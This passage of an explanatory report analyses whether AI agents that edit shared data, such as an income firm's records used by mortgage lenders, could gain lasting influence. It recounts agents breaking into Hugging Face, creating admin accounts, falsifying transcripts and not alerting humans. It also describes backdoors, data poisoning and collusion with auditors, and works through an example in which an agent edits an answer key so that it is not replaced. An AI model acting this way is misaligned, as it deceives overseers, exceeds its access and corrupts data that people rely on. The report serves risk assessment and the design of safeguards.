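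That veto looks a little like separation of duties. It worked much less well in another case, where an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

The larger problem is that the agents had a common goal. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined the attack. If the income firm had one agent approve another's changes to the cleaning program, it would be protected only if the second agent was willing to object. This is only one incident, and the model had special training in teamwork, but it gives reason to doubt that copies of a model will police one another.

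Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that no agent alerted a human, though between three and six considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one.

Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing so the others could learn something. One group ran experiments that could crash an agent or spoil its task. The volunteers it recruited had little computing budget left or believed they had already failed. An agent near the end of its run has little to lose, so audit logs are unlikely to deter it.

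On July 13, one agent accidentally posted under another's name, and a few agents began digitally signing their messages. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### False entries in the transcripts

Each agent's run produced a transcript, which is meant to record every command and its result. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that the agent had falsified. The researchers found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications. The 7% covers only agents that had used the message board during this incident, so it does not show how often agents in general falsify records.

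When the agents reasoned about transcripts, they had only the automated scorer in mind. They reasoned very often about getting past automated security checks at both companies, but only rarely about hiding from humans. The misleading label on the code change at Hugging Face was also concealment, whoever it was meant to fool.

When an agent processes data, a transcript like this serves as a provenance record. If the agent can alter the transcript, it may describe a correct calculation that never took place, so it is important to have a log outside the agent's reach. Hugging Face had its own log of more than 17,000 events and used it to reconstruct the break-in before anyone had connected the break-in to OpenAI.

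OpenAI made that connection on July 20, a week after the attack ended. It had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. In the cleanup, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages.

It had good reason to be thorough, because on July 19 agents running on a different unreleased model had found material that earlier agents left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. This did not require the earlier and later agents to have planned it together. If an agent at the income firm had falsified Ana's record, correcting the record would not be enough, because a later agent could use anything else the first one had left in shared storage.

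## Does control of shared data give lasting influence?

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and they showed no interest in what the site's users did afterward. If they had scrambled every public dataset there, they would have harmed thousands of organizations without gaining anything. The ability to cause that harm would not have been enough to give them power over those organizations.

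### Influence and damage

In this report, influence means a lasting ability to change other people's decisions in a way that serves an aim. The effect must push decisions in a particular direction, and whoever causes it must be able to predict it. Damage alone is not influence, because it can be brief, undirected and aimless.

By this test, Equifax's coding error was damage, because it raised some people's scores and lowered others' without anyone intending either. The hackers who falsely announced explosions at the White House chose a direction, but stock prices recovered within about six minutes. The LIBOR traders at Barclays came closest to influence, because they spent years trying to move the rate in the direction they wanted. However, they could move it only by a fraction of a basis point, which could make their desk money but gave them no say over what anyone else did.

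An agent has influence when it can steer decisions repeatedly and predictably. If it lowers Ana's recorded income once and her lender refuses the mortgage, it has steered only one decision. It would have influence if it could do the same next month to anyone it chose, knowing that refusals would follow.

### Five premises

The argument that write access could give an AI system this kind of influence has five premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

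1. Access: an AI agent gains write access to data that many organizations use.
2. Secrecy: its changes stay unnoticed for long enough to matter.
3. Reliance: the organizations act on the data.
4. Foresight: the agent can predict how they will react.
5. Accumulation: the effects add up to power that is hard to reverse.

Access is the easiest to grant. Firms give agents write access to save labor, and at OpenAI a login meant for fetching software also let agents leave files for one another. A processor with thousands of customers has more to lose than most firms, so it may have a person check an agent's work before it reaches the live data, as Google's product does. It is less clear how long that person will keep reading carefully. The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, in which the developer of the Claude models assesses the dangers of its own systems, considers serious sabotage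 very unlikely while people closely review what AI systems do. It considers sabotage "highly plausible" once AI systems routinely do major technical work with very little oversight, though the likelihood would also depend on the systems' goals and on monitoring.

Secrecy is harder, because larger effects are easier to detect. Suppose the income firm handles a million mortgage applicants a year, their payments are spread evenly between 20% and 50% of their true income, and every lender uses Ana's 40% rule. If an agent cuts all recorded incomes by 7%, the same cut that turns Ana's $5,700 into $5,300, about 94,000 applicants (9.4%) go from approval to refusal. But the average recorded income also falls by 7%, and anyone who charts it monthly will see the drop. If the agent cuts only 1% of the records, the average hardly moves, but only about 940 decisions change, and an audit of 299 records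 would probably still expose the tampering.

If the agent knew how much each applicant wanted to borrow, it could alter only the 940 records that change a decision. An auditor would then need about 3,200 checks instead of 299 for the same chance of finding an altered record. Limiting what an agent can read makes its steering less precise and easier to catch, though the agent can still corrupt data.

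Reliance is strongest where software applies a rule to a number and nobody checks the rule or the number. People can rely on bad data too, as the World Health Organization did when it paused a drug trial three days after the second Surgisphere paper. But important decisions usually draw on several sources and on people who debate them, so people tend to suspect a feed that contradicts everything else. This protection weakens if the other sources come from the same processor, or if an AI system has combined them into one summary before anyone debates them.

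The agent can predict the first effects of changing a record much better than the later ones, because people adjust. It can work out exactly which recorded income would get Ana refused under a 40% rule. It may not even need to see the lender's decision, because if a second lender asks for her record a week later, the first one probably refused her. But suppose the agent lowers all recorded incomes by 7% and nobody finds out. Lenders will gradually notice that their borrowers default less often than expected at a 40% limit, and they may raise it. A limit of 43% would cancel the effect, and Ana would get her mortgage with a recorded income of $5,300.

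However, lenders can learn only from the loans they make. If the agent lowers the recorded incomes of agency workers alone and lenders turn most of them down, lenders will have little evidence that these workers would have repaid. An error that causes refusals can therefore last longer than one that causes bad loans, because bad loans eventually show up as missed payments.

Accumulation has the least support. Some effects of false data last, such as when someone else buys the house Ana wanted, but they don't give the agent lasting power. Thousands of refused mortgages would not give it control over a lender, let alone a government. Once someone finds the fault, the lenders can go back to using pay slips within days.

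The best reply is that some datasets matter far more than income records. People decide what to do about AI partly from test results, incident reports and research data, and AI developers train new models on data that older models have written or edited. Anthropic reasons in a similar way. Each danger it lists weakens something, such as safety research, that might have prevented a later catastrophe, though none leads directly to mass harm.

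Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents will tamper with such data. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, agents covertly changed code and mislabeled transcripts to influence later outcomes. These case studies of failures in invented high-stakes situations show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary work.

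Multiplying the probabilities of the five premises would understate the chance that all of them hold, because a very capable agent would make all of them more likely. If each premise has a probability of 50%, multiplying gives about 3%. But suppose there is an even chance that the agent is very capable, and that each premise has a probability of 90% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Each premise still has a probability of 50% overall, but the chance that all five hold is about 30%. These figures are invented, but they show that five separate doubts can lower the overall probability less than they appear to. An obstacle that would stop even a very capable agent, such as the lenders' freedom to switch to pay slips, is a stronger reason for doubt.

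### What an agent could get from the income firm

Suppose an agent at the income firm can edit the cleaning program and the master table, and nobody reviews its changes. What could it gain?

The most obvious use of this control is to get money. The agent could raise the recorded incomes of a hundred accomplices, who could each borrow $30,000, for a total of $3 million. It would need people, or stolen identities, to apply for the loans and collect the money. The lenders would discover the fraud within months, when the repayments stopped. A dishonest clerk with the same access could do this just as well, and lenders already look for this kind of fraud.

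The AI could also try to punish or weaken a group. For example, it could lower the recorded incomes of everyone who works for a regulator investigating its developer. Some of them would lose their mortgages, but it is hard to see how this would end the investigation. They would have steady government salaries and pay slips to prove the records wrong, and they would soon learn that their colleagues had the same problem.

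A more ambitious agent might try to move a market. If it lowers all recorded incomes in one district by 7%, lenders there approve 14% fewer mortgages. House prices might then fall, and someone working with the agent could buy cheaply. But cash buyers and lenders that use other data would take some of the bargains, and nobody could predict how far prices would fall. The change would also be easy to detect for anyone who charts average income by district, which is simple to do. With 20,000 applicants in the district and a standard deviation of $2,000, a $400 drop in the average is about 28 times its standard error of $14.

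All three plans fail at some step between the false number and what the agent wants. A fourth plan has far fewer steps and doesn't involve the lenders.

Suppose the firm considers replacing the agent each year. It tests the agent and a rival product on 1,000 records that people have checked against pay slips, and keeps whichever gets more right. The agent gets 950 right and the rival gets 960. If the agent can edit the answer key, it needs to change only six answers that the rival got right so that they match its own mistakes. Each edit adds a point to the agent's score and takes one from the rival's, so the agent wins by 956 to 954. The firm renews the agent for another year, and the agent keeps its access to the data of all 200 lenders.

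This plan meets every part of the definition. The change has a direction, the firm's reaction is entirely predictable, the effect lasts a year and can be repeated, and the plan serves the aim of staying in place. It also resembles what the OpenAI agents cared about most, the program that would score their test.

It is also the easiest plan to prevent. The firm can keep the answer key and the original pay slips on a system the agent can't reach, and have a person recheck every record on which the two products disagree. The products can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so the person would recheck at most 90 records, including every edit that helped the agent against its rival. A spot check of five or ten records could easily miss six false answers. A firm that can add only one safeguard should probably protect the data it uses to judge the agent.

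### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic's February report comes closest to an official estimate of such dangers, but it covers only the company's own models and only very large-scale harm, such as making a global catastrophe 50% more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways to such harm and rates each by how often the AI would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest of those actions would be (complexity). Four of the pathways resemble the misuse of shared data.

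| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Reassurance from lack of motive | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for future models to use | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |

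*"Lack of motive" refers to Anthropic's finding that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, had no consistent dangerous goals.*

The nearest match is the government pathway, in which an AI system helps decide what information and ideas reach important officials and uses that position to push government actions in directions that suit it. Anthropic expects this would take many carefully chosen interactions with officials and their advisers, none of them suspicious enough to raise an alarm. It believes that, apart from the risk from its models' use at leading AI developers, governments account for most of the risk.

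Anthropic takes some reassurance from governments' caution about new technology, but that caution may not last. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and reports that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Neither figure shows that any important decision depended on one AI system, and an official who drafts e-mails with a chatbot has delegated little. But Anthropic treats limited reliance as a condition of its rating, so the rating might no longer apply if a major government came to rely heavily on such a system for high-stakes decisions.

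The rating for poisoned training data is harder to apply to firms like Ana's. A model that edits its successor's training data has to include enough bad examples to change the successor's behavior, while keeping both the individual examples and their total amount inconspicuous. Anthropic doubts that very subtle poison would have much effect when the successor also learns from a lot of clean data. But Ana's lender receives only one income figure for her, with no clean data to dilute it.

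The eight pathways do not include shared data processors. Anthropic acknowledges many other routes to catastrophe and claims only that the eight, together with others that have similar risk factors and respond to similar safeguards, cover the "vast majority of relevant risk." Falsified statistics that mislead a government would arguably be similar to the government pathway. But the safeguards would differ, because a statistics office would have to catch the falsification, and Anthropic admits it can see much less of what its models do for outside customers.

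The list is also provisional. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* had nine pathways. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a later edition, the AI blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) objected to the method of ruling out a list of dangers and then inferring that the rest are small. Once a company has thought hard about eight dangers and prepared for each, those eight are no longer typical of the dangers it faces. To be confident about unlisted dangers, the company would have to show that its safeguards also stop dangers their designers did not have in mind. This criticism is fair and applies particularly to shared data, since safeguards built around one company's models do little to check what an outside processor sends to its customers.

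In February, Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible." METR reviewed a separate version of the assessment, which Anthropic describes as nearly identical to the February section. METR agreed with the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might recognize tests and behave better in them, and it knew of minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about visible misbehavior but much weaker evidence about silent corruption, which could also continue for weeks without causing an incident.

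The rating then rose as the models improved. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for earlier models. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. It renamed the category from "sabotage" to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and raised the rating to "low." Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to thezvi, Anthropic still thought its specific arguments supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

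METR's review of the August section drew on less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the report itself, and for that reason they call their work relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

The higher rating reflects a judgment about the models' motives and abilities, and about how well Anthropic would notice if it were wrong about them. It doesn't reflect any new concern about shared data, since both editions have the same eight pathways.

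### One change or two hundred

The frequency ratings matter here because Anthropic is less worried about pathways that require frequent misbehavior, where a single lapse in unusual circumstances would not be enough. It reasons that a model that misbehaves repeatedly in unrelated settings must have a consistent goal, which tests should reveal.

A shared pipeline could make an AI's lack of a consistent goal less reassuring. If an agent changes one line of the income firm's cleaning program, ordinary software then applies the change every night, for every lender, with no further misbehavior by the agent. If a government's departments all took their figures from one processor, an AI system might mislead them all without communicating with any official. The pathway would move from high frequency toward low frequency, where Anthropic regards the lack of a consistent goal as only moderately reassuring.

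In Anthropic's ratings, however, the low-frequency pathways are all highly complex. An agent that gets only one attempt has to find a place where a small change has a large effect, and then get the change past whoever is watching. More people are also likely to be watching an important shared table than one lender's files.

Concentration could help either the agent or the people trying to stop it. Suppose copies of one AI model work at all 200 lenders, and each copy falsifies its own lender's files, with a 1% chance of being discovered within a year. Alternatively, suppose the agent makes a single change at the income firm, with a 50% chance of being discovered in that year. The table shows the average number of lenders that would still be using false data at the end of the year.

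| | If each discovery ends only that change | If any discovery ends everything |
|---|---|---|
| 200 separate changes | 198 | 27 |
| One shared change | 100 | 100 |

If discoveries stay local, the agents do better working separately, because a lender that finds a problem cleans up only its own files and the other 199 lenders carry on as before. If one discovery alerts every lender, the chance that all 200 copies escape notice is only 13% (0.99²⁰⁰), and the single change does almost four times as well.

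For copies of one AI model, the second case seems more realistic. Anthropic argues that "just a handful" of clear sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw a model from important work or modify it heavily. People react differently to human fraud, because a dishonest clerk at one bank is weak evidence about the clerks at another. Sabotage by one copy of a model can lead to restrictions on every copy, so the model has more reason than separate criminals do to prefer a single, well-placed change.

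The 50% is the weakest assumption. If every lender checked the shared data independently, each with the same 1% chance of spotting the change, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would spot it, and the shared change would do no better than the separate ones. The agent gains from concentration only to the extent that the lenders' checks fail together, for example because they all compare the income firm with the same second source or all assume that somebody else is checking. The income firm's own checks reduce the agent's advantage, since the firm can see shifts across a million records that no lender could see in its own. An agent would therefore find it hard to hide a change at a processor that watches its data closely and has customers who check independently, and much easier at one so reputable that nobody checks.

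Whether influence lasts also depends on how much of it ends when it is discovered. Banerjee and Aarne open with an invented scenario set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers secretly corrupt one widely used American coding agent instead of attacking thousands of programs individually. The agent adds slightly more security flaws than usual, and only to American software. By the time researchers discover this nine months later, the attackers have used the flaws to get into financial, military and industrial systems. Because nobody can tell safe code from unsafe, the country has to rewrite all the code from those months, while Chinese companies gain customers.

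In the scenario, discovery ends the attackers' control of the coding agent, but they keep what they took, and the cleanup adds to their target's losses. The outcome in other cases would depend on what the influence had already been used to gain. Money in an outside account or a copied password survives discovery, as did the access that OpenAI's earlier agents had left behind for later ones, but influence that consists only of the ability to change next month's figures would be lost.

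Users may also be unable to stop relying on a source after they learn that someone has falsified it. LIBOR stayed in use for about a decade after its manipulation scandal, but the people who had manipulated it did not stay in control. If an agent is caught corrupting an indispensable dataset, users will probably keep relying on the dataset, but the agent should not expect to keep control of it.

### Where the aim could come from

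Influence has to serve somebody's aim, and the argument looks different depending on whose it is.

A misaligned AI would have to supply the aim itself. It would need to keep that aim across thousands of separate sessions, or leave instructions that later copies would follow, and it would need a way to get what it wanted from false data. The answer key at the income firm is a plausible case because the aim is simple and the agent needs no help. Schemes involving houses, votes or bank accounts would require accomplices, or at least people who could be fooled for a long time. There is little evidence that any current model has such a stable aim, but this is less reassuring given METR's concern that models may recognize tests.

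A person or a state could also supply the aim, most simply by giving the agent an order. An employee at the income firm who can edit the agent's instruction file could tell it to treat weekend earnings as errors, and the agent might comply in good faith. Nobody would have to tamper with the AI itself, and the change would look ordinary in the log.

Secretly modifying the model is harder but has wider effects. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker, and they describe three grades of subversion. A model with a built-in bias, for instance in favor of a political party, is the least worrying because ordinary tests detect it fairly easily. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A model with a secret loyalty would look for ways to advance the attacker's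 interests without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think the models of the time could not do this but that models might soon be able to.

A backdoor would work quite well against the income firm. An attacker could train a model to read pay slips correctly unless they name a certain employer and carry a code that appears only in live files. The model would pass the firm's tests because they would use invented slips. Comparing reports from several income firms would not reveal the errors if the firms all used the same model.

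Planting a backdoor may take little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents backdoored models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). This result is consistent with Anthropic's doubts about poisoning future models, because teaching a model to react to a rare phrase is much easier than changing its goals. Normal training data hardly ever contain the phrase, so they don't correct the reaction.

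A state also has a better chance with the later premises than an AI acting alone. It already knows what it wants, can wait for years, and has the people and money to exploit a false figure. For example, it could shift a rival's estimates of grain stocks and then trade on the difference. Anthropic claimed in its August report that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. In February, it had noted that it could not fully rule out backdoors planted by adversaries in models that governments use, though it had seen no successful example. Of the three sources of purpose, this one seems the most likely to produce influence in the full sense, because some people want to falsify shared data and have done it before. The influence would then belong to them, with the AI as their tool, at least until a model became capable enough to have its own aims.

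The remaining possibility is that nobody has a plan. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has written stories in which people lose control because their measurements gradually stop describing the world. In one, AI systems run factories, investments and audits, and people judge them by results because they can no longer follow the work. Early on, the systems running a factory collude with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when there was no revenue. People respond sensibly by adding auditors, cameras and satellites, and by penalizing any system whose report later turns out to be false.

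The repairs work for a long time, and they train the systems to avoid anything that would ever lead to a report of trouble. Eventually nobody can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons except by asking another AI system. In the end, the systems take over the sensors so that the reports stay good forever and people can no longer interfere. Christiano did not present this as the most likely future. In the story, AI is somewhat harder to align than Christiano expected, and society handles it more competently than he expected.

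*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies, governments and culture have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work, money and cooperation. As AI systems replace people in these roles, institutions could drift away from what people want without a final takeover, even if no AI system ever seeks power. Shared data could speed this up, because an institution that measures the public's welfare with figures produced by AI systems may not notice when those figures stop matching people's actual welfare. A skeptic can answer that people have repaired bad measures many times, as regulators did with LIBOR, and that voters and customers can tell when their own lives get worse. How well they can correct the problem presumably depends on whether they can still find out why their lives got worse.

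This drift is not strictly influence, since it serves no aim, and a search for a culprit or hidden motive would find nothing. It also falls largely outside Anthropic's rating. The February report included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but thezvi reads the August report as excluding them and criticizes the exclusion because much of the harm in the OpenAI incident was incidental.

At the income firm, it could start with a reasonable target. Suppose the firm rewards its agent for reducing complaints. Since applicants rarely complain about figures that are too high, the agent learns to choose the higher figure in doubtful cases. Over a few years, recorded incomes rise to about 5% above actual incomes. Lenders see more missed payments than they expect and tighten their limit from 40% to 38%. Ana's case is an easy one, so her record still correctly shows an income of $5,700, but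 the lender turns her down because her mortgage would take 39.3% of it.
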